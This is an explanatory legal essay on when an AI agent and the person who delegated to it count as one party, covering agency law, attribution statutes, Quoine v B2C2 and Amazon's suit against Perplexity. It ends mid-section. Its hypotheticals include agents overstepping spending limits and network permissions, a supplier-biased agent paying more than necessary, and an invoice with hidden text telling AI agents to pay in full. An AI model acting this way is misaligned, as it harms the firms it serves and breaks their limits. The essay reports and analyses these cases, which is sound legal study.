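# When an AI agent and the person who delegated to it count as one party

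## What it means to count as one party

Many rules in law and business depend on how many parties take part in an act. A contract or a conspiracy needs at least two, and a firm may want a second person to approve a payment. When one person acts through another, applying these rules requires deciding whether they count as one party or two. Agency law, conflict-of-interest rules and firms' internal controls have ways of deciding this for people. The same problem arises with AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks for someone by taking actions such as sending, buying, writing or approving.

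Suppose Mara, a finance manager, asks an AI agent to prepare a $48,000 payment to one of her firm's vendors. The agent finds the invoice, matches it to the order, fills in the bank details and puts the payment in the queue. Her firm requires two people to approve any payment above $10,000. May Mara be the second approver, since the agent prepared the payment? If not, could she start another AI agent to check the first one's work, and count its approval alongside her own?

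Both ideas sound a little like cheating, because the first depends on counting the agent as someone other than Mara, and the second on counting the new agent as someone other than Mara and the first agent.

### Principal, agent and third party

In agency law, an agent acts for a principal, which can be a person or an organisation, and deals with an outsider called the third party. When a shop's buyer orders stock from a wholesaler, the shop is the principal, the buyer is the agent, and the wholesaler is the third party. The resulting contract is between the shop and the wholesaler. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that third parties need rules of their own because they could never rely on an agent if principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the foolish ones.

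The standard American definition is in section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Its restatements summarise judge-made law, and courts often follow them, although they are not statutes. Agency under section 1.01 has three elements:

- Assent. The principal shows by words or conduct that it wants the agent to act, and the agent agrees.
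- Action on the principal's behalf. The agent is doing the principal's business, and for that reason owes the principal loyalty.
- Control. The agent acts "subject to the principal's control", which in practice means that the principal can give instructions, judge the work and end the relationship.

Mara's firm is the principal, and the vendor is the third party. Mara is an agent of the firm, as employees generally are when they do the firm's business. She is also the delegator, the individual who gave the AI agent its task. If the AI agent were a human whom Mara had brought in to help with her duties, it might be what the American Law Institute calls a subagent, a person whom an agent appoints to do part of the agent's job. The agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Mara would need the firm's authority to appoint a subagent.

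The AI agent fits two of the three elements well enough, because it does the firm's business and the firm can instruct it or switch it off. The problem is the third element, assent. A person agrees to work for someone, but as Desai and Riedl point out, people build and launch software without anything that amounts to the software's consent.

### The Restatement on computer programs

Comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement says that a computer program cannot act as a principal or as an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the next sentence, which classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". An instrumentality is a tool that a person uses to change their own legal position.

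Only persons can be principals or agents. As Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains, the Restatement defines a person as anything with the capacity to hold legal rights and owe legal duties. Human beings qualify, and so do companies and governments, because some body of law gives them that capacity. Animals do not, regardless of their intelligence. The drafters' notes cite one case in which a robber's dogs counted as a dangerous weapon and another in which a dog could not be sued. The drafters put programs in the same category as animals, relying on a single article from 2000, which argued that a programmed machine owes no duties, has no will or interests of its own and cannot be sued.

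That article described software much simpler than anything Mara would be using, and the drafters hedged their sentence with the words "at present". Powell thinks systems that can cope with unforeseen situations should already count as persons. Kolt lists many scholars on each side of the wider dispute over whether agency law fits software at all. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) finds that no legal system has yet given legal personhood to an AI system. A few places recognise organisations that run partly on code, but the legal person is the organisation rather than the code.

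So the AI agent is not Mara's agent in the legal sense. But its actions still move money, and a court hearing a dispute over a payment still has to decide whose act it was. If the court held that the payment was nobody's act, the vendor would have no counterparty. If it held that the payment was the program's own act, the counterparty would be something that owns nothing and cannot appear in court. The court could instead attribute the act to a person or firm, meaning treat it as that person's or firm's own.

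Air Canada tried the second route after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. According to Blycha and colleagues, the airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about deployers, the organisations that put AI agents to work. If a deployer configured an agent, gave it credentials and presented it to the public as acting for the organisation, a court will probably treat the agent as the deployer's instrument and hold the deployer responsible for the agent's actions.

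Mara and the firm both use the agent. Mara typed the request, and the firm owns the account, the licence and the money. Calling the agent an instrument "of the persons who use it" therefore doesn't settle which of them it counts as one party with. The answer depends on the purpose of the question.

### Five questions inside one

Blycha and colleagues list six things the law must be able to establish about every act of an AI agent: for whom it acts, with what authority, whether that person has the legal capacity to do the act, what rights and duties follow, whether anyone can enforce them, and who is liable for harm. The list is built around dealings between organisations and covers contracts and compensation closely, but it omits knowledge, conflicts of interest and approval, which cause at least as much trouble inside a firm. Five questions help in counting parties: who is bound, who knew,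 who has a conflict of interest, who can check, and who pays.

Suppose the agent, while preparing the payment, writes to the vendor and accepts a revised delivery date. If that message commits anybody, it commits the firm, not Mara personally. Desai and Riedl explain that when an authorised human agent makes a deal for a principal the other side knows about, the deal is between the principal and the other side. Here the AI agent, Mara and the firm count as one party when deciding who is bound, and the vendor has no reason to distinguish between them.

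The vendor may have trouble finding out what the agent was allowed to agree to. Blycha and colleagues describe a payment between two companies' agents, Alice and Bob, which connect using digital keys and access tokens. These credentials show that each agent may enter the other's systems. But the limits on what Alice may pay and what Bob may instruct are in documents that neither agent can read during the transaction.

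Suppose the inbox that the agent searched held a message from the vendor saying that the invoice was wrong and the firm owed only $38,000. The agent retrieved the message along with forty others, but Mara never saw it. If a clerk had read it in the course of the job, a court would ordinarily treat the firm as knowing what the clerk knew, even if the clerk told nobody. Lawyers call this imputation. Whether it works the same way when no human has read the message is a separate question from whether the payment binds the firm. The answer matters because a payer who knew the true figure has a weaker claim to get the extra $10,000 back.

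**Who is conflicted?** Suppose Mara's brother owns a third of the vendor. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and must not deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party. Mara might say that she left the choice of vendor to the AI agent, which has no family or financial tie to the vendor. But she wrote its instructions, and could have written them to favor her brother. Because the firm is the party that needs protecting, it makes sense to treat Mara and the AI agent as one party and the firm as another. If all three counted as one party, as they do in contract law, there would be no conflict, because nobody can have a conflict of interest with themselves.

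(The firm can still consent. Mara would have to act in good faith, disclose the facts that would reasonably affect its judgment, and deal fairly with it.)

The two-person rule counts people within the firm separately, although the vendor treats them all as one customer. The rule would be useless if the finance department treated them that way too. If the AI agent is Mara's instrument, then she prepared the payment, much as she would have with a spreadsheet, and when she approves it, only one person has exercised judgment. Running a second agent doesn't change this, and the words "two people" exclude it anyway. Approval rules differ a good deal in what they require of the second reviewer, and a firm could redraft its own to allow software. But the firm would also need some reason to expect the second agent to catch what the first one missed, which is a factual question about the two systems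 that legal classification can't answer.

Suppose a colleague has authorised his AI agent to answer routine requests, and it approves Mara's payment while he is on holiday. Under an American Law Institute rule, when an agent performs an act that the principal may not delegate, the principal has not performed it. If the firm wanted the colleague's own judgment, the agent's approval does not replace it, even if the agent has broad authority over his correspondence.

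**Who pays?** Finally, suppose the bank details were forged and the $48,000 goes to a thief. The firm normally still owes the vendor the money. It may try to recover its loss from the bank, from Mara if she was careless, or from the AI agent's supplier, the company that builds or runs the agent or its underlying model. The supplier could end up paying even though it was not a party to the payment and had no say in approving it.

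Employers are also liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employers themselves are not at fault. This is vicarious liability, and it requires an employee. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales* (July 2026) covers non-deliberate harms, including those that arise when software does the work. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce thinks AI has no legal personality in English law, so nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system as such, although an employer may be liable for staff who use one. In Mara's case, an injured outsider would look for carelessness by a human being or by the firm itself.

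### How an AI agent differs from an employee

Comparing the AI agent to a very fast junior employee helps with the first question, where the main issue is the firm's responsibility for the deal. The comparison becomes less reliable for the later questions.

An employee who diverts a payment can be sacked, sued or prosecuted, but an AI agent has no money to lose and no legal personality, so nobody can sue it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares this to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's killing spree but could never punish the employee, and argues that AI agents put the law in roughly this position. The paper proposes a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, that could hold property and be sued. Until something like this exists, liability has to fall on a person or organisation other than the agent.

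Desai and Riedl worry less about the missing penalties because engineers can build limits into software. Engineers can make a program report what it has done and leave it little room to disobey, whereas a human agent can much more easily ignore an instruction to report. This argument is persuasive for a log that the payment system writes automatically, but less so for an account that the model writes itself.

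An AI agent can also copy itself, which makes it unclear how many actors there are. Arbel and colleagues describe a householder who asks an AI agent to speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and calls in several other companies' models, and one of these systems authorises the use of a defence contractor's network. For some purposes, it hardly matters whether the agent and its copies are one actor or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues call the link between each AI action and a human principal "thin" identity, and once that link is established, a court can begin to ask who is bound and who should pay. "Thick" identity means telling the AI agents apart from one another, as lasting entities with goals of their own.

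The two-person rule needs more than a thin separation between approvers. To find a second human approver, Mara has to persuade a colleague, who may say no, but she can add a second AI agent with a click. A court deciding responsibility would want to trace both agents back to Mara, and that connection to her is also the best reason not to count them as two approvers.

The supplier's influence on an AI agent has no close parallel among employees. A college may shape its students' habits, but it doesn't keep instructing them once they have jobs. An AI agent's supplier trains the model and may also write the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives along with each user's request. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a shopper who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because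 the company behind the agent has an arrangement with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. The shopper may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

Mara's payment could go wrong in the same way without anyone at her firm intending it. If both AI agents come from the same supplier, whatever the supplier built into the agent that prepared the payment may also be in the agent that checks it.

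## When an agent's acts and knowledge are treated as its principal's

A few weeks later, Mara tells her AI agent to restock the firm's packing materials and spend no more than $5,000. The agent orders $48,000 worth from a wholesaler. The wholesaler ships the goods and sends an invoice, which the firm doesn't want to pay.

If a human buyer had placed the order, the wholesaler could argue that the buyer had actual authority, that the firm had made it look as if the buyer had authority, or that the firm approved the order afterwards. The American Law Institute's Restatement treats programs as tools, so none of these arguments applies directly to software. They still matter because some scholars want courts to use them by analogy, and the statutes on automated contracts leave parts of agency law in place.

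### Actual authority

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done. The belief has to rest on what the principal has said or done.

Instructions never cover everything, so actual authority under section 2.02 includes some implied authority. In Desai and Riedl's example, a boss hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask questions. The document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, because the boss stressed the deadline and didn't mention cost. If the boss had set a limit of $110, the FedEx delivery would have been unauthorised, however sensible it seemed.

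Mara set a limit of "no more than $5,000." A court might forgive an order that came to $5,080 with delivery charges, but no reasonable buyer could read that limit as permission to spend $48,000.

Nobody knows how to examine a program's beliefs, so a court using this test would have to ask what a reasonable buyer with the same instructions and information would have understood. That works fairly well even for strange behaviour. Desai and Riedl mention a hypothetical from an OpenAI paper in which an AI agent told to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake buys a ticket to Japan. No reasonable buyer would think the request covered the flight. The test also works for an agent that loses track of the $5,000 limit during a long task, since an employee doesn't gain authority by forgetting a limit.

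The harder cases involve conflicting information. The agent might have found a current memo in which the finance director told buyers to order $50,000 of packing materials before prices rose. A reasonable buyer might think the memo overrode Mara's limit. A message from the wholesaler that the limit had gone up would make no difference, because only the principal's side can expand the agent's authority.

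How the agent placed the order also matters. If it placed ten orders of $4,800 each, the first was within the limit, and the wholesaler can enforce that one on actual authority alone. A single order for $48,000 is harder to divide, because Mara never agreed to any part of that bargain.

### Apparent authority

The wholesaler will probably say that it had never heard of the $5,000 limit. Apparent authority protects sellers in this position. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, the wholesaler must show that it reasonably believed the buyer had authority, and that this belief came from something the principal said or did.

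The firm might have opened an account with the wholesaler, named the AI agent as an authorised buyer and paid for twenty of its earlier orders without complaint. Most sellers would conclude that the agent could buy packing materials, but whether they would conclude that it could buy $48,000 worth depends on the size of the earlier orders. If those were usually between $30,000 and $60,000, the firm would have to pay, and its private limit on the agent would be no defence. If none had been above $6,000, a careful sales manager would have phoned the firm to check.

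A human agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority. If a firm's human buyer writes "I can spend up to $50,000", the wholesaler can't rely on that sentence, because it came from the buyer, not the firm. But if an AI agent is only the firm's tool, the same sentence is the firm's own statement, much like an email that Mara typed herself. So a firm that insists its AI agent is only a tool loses a protection that agency law would have given it.

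The wholesaler might also point to the digital credentials that the firm issued to the agent. Issuing them was the firm's own act, and it shows that the firm let the agent place orders. But as Blycha and colleagues point out, technical authorisation doesn't establish legal authority, and the credentials may not show how large the orders could be. If they included a spending limit that the wholesaler's system could read, the wholesaler could no longer claim to have been misled. Desai and Riedl think software could do better than people here, since a system can require information about an agent's authority before a deal goes ahead, whereas the law mostly relies on human agents to volunteer it.

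### Ratification

Even if the agent had neither kind of authority, the firm can ratify the order by approving it afterwards, which has the same effect as authorising it from the start. The wholesaler would have to show that the firm agreed, either in words or through conduct that makes sense only if it agreed. The firm must also have known the material facts, and it must accept the whole transaction or none of it.

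A warehouse manager who knows the price and the limit might start using the boxes when they arrive. If the manager has the power to approve purchases of that size, the firm has probably ratified the purchase. If Mara instead writes that the firm will keep $5,000 worth and send back the rest, she has proposed a new deal, which the wholesaler can refuse. If the wholesaler learns of the problem and withdraws before the firm has decided, the firm can no longer ratify.

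Desai and Riedl describe a company owner whose AI tools handled customer service and sometimes quoted the wrong prices. He chose to honour those prices, so there was no need to settle whether he may already have been legally bound by them.

The knowledge requirement is hard to apply to a firm that automates its purchasing. The warehouse system might log the delivery, and another AI agent might match the invoice to the order and pay it. This looks like approval to the wholesaler, but nobody at the firm knows that the order was more than nine times the limit. A principal normally isn't bound by a ratification it made without knowing the material facts, unless it was aware that it didn't know them. A firm that deliberately arranged for nobody to look at its invoices may therefore still be bound.

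### Statutes that attribute the output to the user

Legislatures have attributed a program's output to whoever uses the program. In the United States, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing it, but such a program isn't an agent in the legal sense. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what the programs did. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' comments apply this rule to the output of a person's programs, on the ground that someone who uses a tool is responsible for the results.

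Under these rules, the firm and the wholesaler probably have a contract for $48,000. But section 14 leaves ordinary contract law in place, including the law of mistake. An American court may release a party from a contract made by mistake if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. So it still matters whether the wholesaler should have been suspicious.

The Act's special rule for errors wouldn't help Mara, because her own program made the error. The rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 and gets no chance to correct it. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

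Some statutes give the user a defence when the software malfunctions. A legislative text reproduced by ICT Policy Africa treats an automated message as the user's own unless the user proves that the system "did not properly execute such programming". That defence makes sense for a program with a bug, but it's hard to apply to a language model that orders too much, because the software may have run exactly as its makers built it to.

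The most recent international text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, was written with AI in mind. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in July 2024 as a template for national legislation. It covers non-deterministic systems, whose output can vary even when the input stays the same. UNCITRAL's accompanying guide (2025) describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality of their own.

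Article 7 provides that:

- If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies. It might be in a contract between them or in the rules of a trading platform.
- Otherwise, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, along with the nature of the contract and the customs of the trade. The person need not have known about the action.
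- A person can't avoid attribution just because the result was unexpected.

Attribution only identifies the person behind the output. UNCITRAL leaves the consequences to other law and explains that Article 7 doesn't displace agency law, since the person using the system may be using it for someone else. If a court decided that Mara was the user, the order would be attributed to her, and the court would then have to decide whether she had authority to place it for the firm. If the firm let her spend $100,000 on supplies, the $5,000 limit was only her own precaution, and the firm would have to pay. If the firm had limited Mara herself to $5,000, the wholesaler would again have to argue apparent authority, this time Mara's.

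Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, would stop the wholesaler from relying on the order if the firm could not reasonably have expected the agent to place it, and the wholesaler knew or should have known that the firm didn't expect it. An unremarkable order from a regular customer would not meet the second condition, so the firm would have to pay. An order eight times the size of the customer's previous largest might meet it.

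Both conditions may change as people become more familiar with AI agents. Blycha and colleagues argue that deployers should foresee harm from agents exceeding their instructions, now that such incidents have been published. They are writing about negligence, but the wholesaler could likewise argue that the firm should have expected overspending. The firm could answer that the wholesaler had read about the same incidents and should have checked a large order from an AI agent before shipping it.

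It isn't clear that any country has adopted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's (2025) overview of enactments, dated 26 May 2025, has no column for it. That isn't conclusive, because reporting is voluntary and some countries could have borrowed parts of the text. Adoption may simply take time. According to the UN Information Service (2024), over a hundred jurisdictions have enacted laws based on UNCITRAL's other texts on electronic commerce. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the newer texts, including the Model Law.

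Businesses can also settle the matter by contract without waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this purpose for a European Law Institute project (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), but the institute has not yet approved them.

### What the principal knows

Some disputes depend on what a firm knew when it acted. Under the imputation rule in section 5.03 of the Restatement, a principal has notice of any fact that its agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. Without this rule, a firm could have its employees receive bad news and then claim ignorance. The main exceptions are for agents who turn against the principal and for agents who owe someone else a duty of secrecy. An agent with several principals can easily owe such a duty.

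In Mara's earlier task, the AI agent retrieved the vendor's message correcting the bill from $48,000 to $38,000, but no human read it. Section 5.03 doesn't cover this directly, because the program isn't legally an agent. But other American rules have some of the same effects. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a firm can receive an electronic message "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, an organisation has notice of a message from the time it would have reached the right person if the organisation had been reasonably diligent.

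These rules help to show that the firm had notice of the correct figure, which isn't the same as knowing it. The difference could decide who keeps the extra $10,000. A payer can usually recover an overpayment even if it carelessly failed to discover the right amount, but usually not if it knew the right amount and paid more anyway. The vendor therefore has a good argument for keeping the money if the agent's retrieving the message is like a clerk's reading it, but probably has to return the money if it is more like leaving the message in an unopened envelope.

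Neither comparison is quite right. The agent did process the message, and could perhaps have summarised it correctly if Mara had asked. But an agent can search thousands of documents in a few minutes, and it would be unreasonable to treat the firm as knowing everything in them. The requirement that a fact be material to the agent's duties helps here. An agent that matches invoices to orders ought to catch a message correcting an invoice, but it has no such duty to notice a remark about the vendor's rent in an unrelated file. The same reasoning should exclude most of what a model picked up in training. If the training data included an old news story about the vendor's debts, it would be absurd to treat every business using the model as knowing about them.

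Under the adverse-interest exception in section 5.04, a principal doesn't have notice of what a disloyal agent knows if the agent acts against the principal and intends to serve only the agent's own purposes or someone else's. For example, if a vendor bribes a firm's clerk to approve inflated invoices, the vendor can't defend itself by arguing that the firm knew about the fraud through the clerk. But the principal does have notice if that is necessary to protect an outsider who dealt with the principal in good faith, or if the principal knowingly keeps the benefit of what the agent did. Courts can apply the exception narrowly. In *Kirschner v KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court held that it applies only if the agent has totally abandoned the principal's interests.

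An AI agent that makes a mistake while doing the firm's business doesn't meet this standard. An agent that pays $450 for an item available at $425 because the agent's supplier has a deal with the seller probably doesn't either, since the shopper still gets the item. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Cheong and co-authors, suggests that AI agents pursue interests of their own only in very exceptional cases. For now, the exception is more likely to matter when an outsider takes control of the agent. For example, a vendor could hide text in its invoice telling any AI agent to ignore corrections and pay the full amount. The agent has no intentions that a court would recognise, but the court could still ask whose purposes the payment served. The vendor could hardly claim to have dealt in good faith after planting the instruction.

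### *Quoine v B2C2*

The best-known case about a program's knowledge arose from seven cryptocurrency trades on 19 April 2017. Quoine, a Singapore company, ran an exchange on which customers could trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine also traded there, using a program that took prices from other exchanges and posted offers to keep the market active. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program written by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen.

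B2C2's program based its prices on the other offers on the exchange. Boonen had realised that there might sometimes be too few offers, so he gave the program fallback prices. The fallback price for selling one ether was 10 bitcoin, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On the day of the trades, Quoine's program had stopped posting new offers because staff had changed some passwords without updating the program's access. As the other offers ran out, B2C2's program switched to its fallback price. The shortage also led the exchange's software to calculate that two customers trading with borrowed funds no longer had enough collateral. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate.

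No human knew about the trades as they happened. Quoine's chief technology officer discovered them the next day and reversed them, even though the exchange's terms described completed trades as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

One of Quoine's defences was that the two customers had bought the ether by mistake. Under Singapore law, the contracts would be void only if B2C2 had known about the mistake. A court could also set them aside if B2C2 should have known and had behaved unconscionably. But B2C2's program had made the sales, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

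The courts looked at what Boonen knew because he had written the program. It was deterministic, so it would always do the same thing in the same circumstances, and it had no state of mind to examine. Boonen had decided in advance what it would do, so his knowledge was the closest equivalent to a human seller's. In 2020, the Court of Appeal was willing to consider anything he had learned up to the time of the trades, as well as what he knew when he wrote the program.

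The court asked whether Boonen had set the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and whether he had meant to take advantage of such a buyer. The majority concluded he hadn't, since he had chosen the price to protect B2C2 when market information was missing. It also thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the contracts' terms. B2C2 won on this claim by four judges to one, although it lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

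Lord Mance, formerly of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. Such a trader would have seen immediately that something had gone badly wrong. On this view, B2C2 shouldn't keep a windfall just because a computer collected it before any human could notice.

### A model whose behaviour nobody wrote

The majority's approach depends on a programmer having chosen what the program would do. The trial judge recognised this and left open how the law should treat a computer that might be said to have a mind of its own.

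If B2C2 had used a language-model agent with instructions to trade ether profitably, the agent might also have offered ether at 10 bitcoin when it detected that the market was nearly empty. But nobody would have written that price or a rule for setting it. The engineers who trained the model would probably never have thought about this exchange.

The person most like Boonen would be whoever gave the agent its instructions. Testing that person's knowledge works if the instructions were to find and exploit malfunctioning exchanges. If they were only to trade profitably, the person knew nothing about any mistake, and B2C2 would win easily. Traders would then be safer if they gave less specific instructions and monitored their agents less.

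There may also be a record of the agent's reasoning, which might include the sentence "This buyer's system seems to be broken, so sell quickly." That would be very damaging in a human trader's notes, but under the majority's approach it might not matter, because no human wrote or read it. A court could avoid this strange result by treating the record like an employee's knowledge. But a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of why it acted, and if the record could be used against traders, some would stop keeping one.

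UNCITRAL's drafting group considered a rule under which a person's state of mind could be inferred from how a system was designed and the circumstances in which it was used, but left the matter to judges. Article 8 of the Model Law is closer to Lord Mance's approach, because it considers what a party should have known and doesn't require anyone to have thought about the trade beforehand. This leaves traders less certain that a surprising deal will stand. For agents whose behaviour nobody explicitly programmed, that uncertainty seems preferable to a rule that benefits people who don't check what their agents might do.

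### Agent or tool

A regular wholesaler that had no reason to be suspicious usually gets paid whether a court calls the AI agent an agent or a tool.

The difference is clearer if the AI agent finds an unfamiliar seller online, opens an account and orders $48,000 of boxes on credit. Mara never authorised the order, and the firm has done nothing to make this seller think she did. Under agency rules, the firm would not have to pay. If a human had placed the order, the seller could sue that person for claiming authority they didn't have, but it can't sue a program. In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, Hoppe (2026) identifies the same problem with digital wallets controlled by AI agents, which can move money "without becoming legally responsible for what they do". Treating the program as a tool puts the loss on the firm, which chose to use it and could have limited its spending.

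Agency rules protect users from some of their software's stranger decisions. Since at least 2009, Samir Chopra and Laurence White have argued for applying agency law to contracts made by software. A firm that takes reasonable care might well object to paying for whatever its software orders, especially when the seller could easily have asked for confirmation.

Desai and Riedl think it's a mistake to equate software with human agents, partly because the threat of penalties doesn't affect a program. They also worry that if software became a legal person, companies could use it as a shield against liability. They would rather treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. An AI agent looking for blueberries at no more than $4.00 a pint can't buy any unless the shop's system cooperates, so the connection between the two systems is a good place to enforce limits.

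This is a good argument for giving Mara's agent a payment card with a $5,000 limit, which would have stopped the order. But Mara gave the limit only as an instruction, and the model didn't follow it. Someone still has to decide who pays when a firm could have built in a limit and didn't.

Kolt distinguishes AI agents from earlier AI systems that were only tools. A user might tell an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform. The agent would need to work out which platforms it may use, when to ask for consent and whether it can delegate some of the work. Agency law has long covered such questions of authority and loyalty, which the law on ordinary tools barely addresses. But Kolt thinks the usual remedies may not work, because it may be hard to monitor or discipline systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed.

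Desai and Riedl object that Kolt focuses on harm to principals and neglects third parties, such as Mara's wholesaler. This criticism is reasonable for contracts, but it doesn't show that Kolt is mistaken about the problems that can arise between Mara and her agent. Both articles also reject simply applying the rules for human agents to software.

In his 2001 article *Contracting with Electronic Agents*, Anthony Bellia noted that contracts are supposed to rest on consent, but existing doctrine gave no clear answer about deals that programs arranged between themselves. If neither user foresaw the terms, it's hard to say when either agreed to them. Agency law doesn't easily solve this problem, because a program can't consent to being an agent. Treating the program as a tool doesn't entirely solve it either, because its user may not get to read the contract first, as someone signing with a pen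 can.

Contract law generally goes by appearances. A firm that gives an AI agent its name and account and sends it to buy things looks willing to buy them. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the lack of human review doesn't prevent a contract. But UNCITRAL notes that advances in AI have revived the question of whether the output of an unpredictable system can express its user's will.

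Shawn Bayern is sceptical that software needs a new legal status, because people can already give its output legal effect by agreement. For example, two companies could agree to trade at whatever price a program calculates. Bayern has also argued that someone could set up an American limited liability company, write an operating agreement that makes the company follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. The company would be the legal party to its contracts, and the program would effectively run it.

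Critics doubt that courts would accept this. Under the uniform act that many states have used as a basis for their laws, a company normally has to dissolve after ninety days without members. Delaware may offer a more direct route. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that the state has proposed a new type of corporate entity designed for AI agents. A seller dealing with such an entity could sue it, but would want to know whether it had any money.

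*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that even legal personhood wouldn't make AI systems suitable as legal agents. A human agent is supposed to put one principal's interests first, but an AI agent follows instructions from the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the product, and the user. The developer's instructions can override the user's. Cheong and co-authors reject the idea that an AI agent could be the subagent of the company that provides it, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests ahead of those of the agent who appointed it.

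But human agents also follow rules that their principals didn't write. If a homeowner tells an estate agent to hide a crack in the wall from buyers, the estate agent should refuse, and doing so isn't disloyal. A model's safety rules can work in much the same way. A supplier's instruction to favour a seller that pays the supplier commission is different. If Mara's agent had chosen the wholesaler because of such an instruction, it would be harder to say that the order was entirely hers.

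## Whether the user or the supplier is acting

When Mara asks her AI agent to log in to a vendor's website, much of the computing, including the choice of what to click next, happens in a data centre on the supplier's machines. Suppose the vendor has told the supplier to keep its software off the site. Whether the supplier has defied the vendor depends on whether Mara or the supplier counts as the one who logged in.

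Some rules depend on who entered a computer, listened to a conversation or learned a secret. A court that applies one of them to an AI agent has to decide whether the agent's supplier did the thing itself or only helped the user do it. This question didn't matter to the wholesaler that shipped $48,000 of packing materials, because it wanted payment from the firm and the agent's supplier had bought nothing.

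### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can search Amazon for a product and buy it through the user's own account. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of the site. An agent can identify itself with a user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to each website it visits. Perplexity declined to use one that would reveal the Assistant, so Amazon couldn't easily tell the Assistant from a human shopper.

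Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon complained twice more to Perplexity's chief executive in September and sued in November. Perplexity responded that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

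Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts while the case continued. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Perplexity entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She relied on *Facebook v Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a website that combined a person's social media accounts. The Ninth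 Circuit held it liable for continuing to use Facebook, with its users' permission, after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges compared it to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then walks into the bank with a shotgun, in which case the bank can throw him out even though the friend agreed to let him use the box.

The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction about a week later, before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung was still considering different comparisons. One, quoted by Stockopedia, was that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. This is very close to the safe deposit box comparison, and Amazon would probably have won if the judges had adopted it.

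### Why the Ninth Circuit said the user went in

On 4 August 2026, a three-judge panel vacated the injunction. The opinion, by Judge Milan Smith, depended on the meaning of "access". The judges took that meaning from *Van Buren v United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. They then considered two ways in which Perplexity might have entered Amazon's systems.

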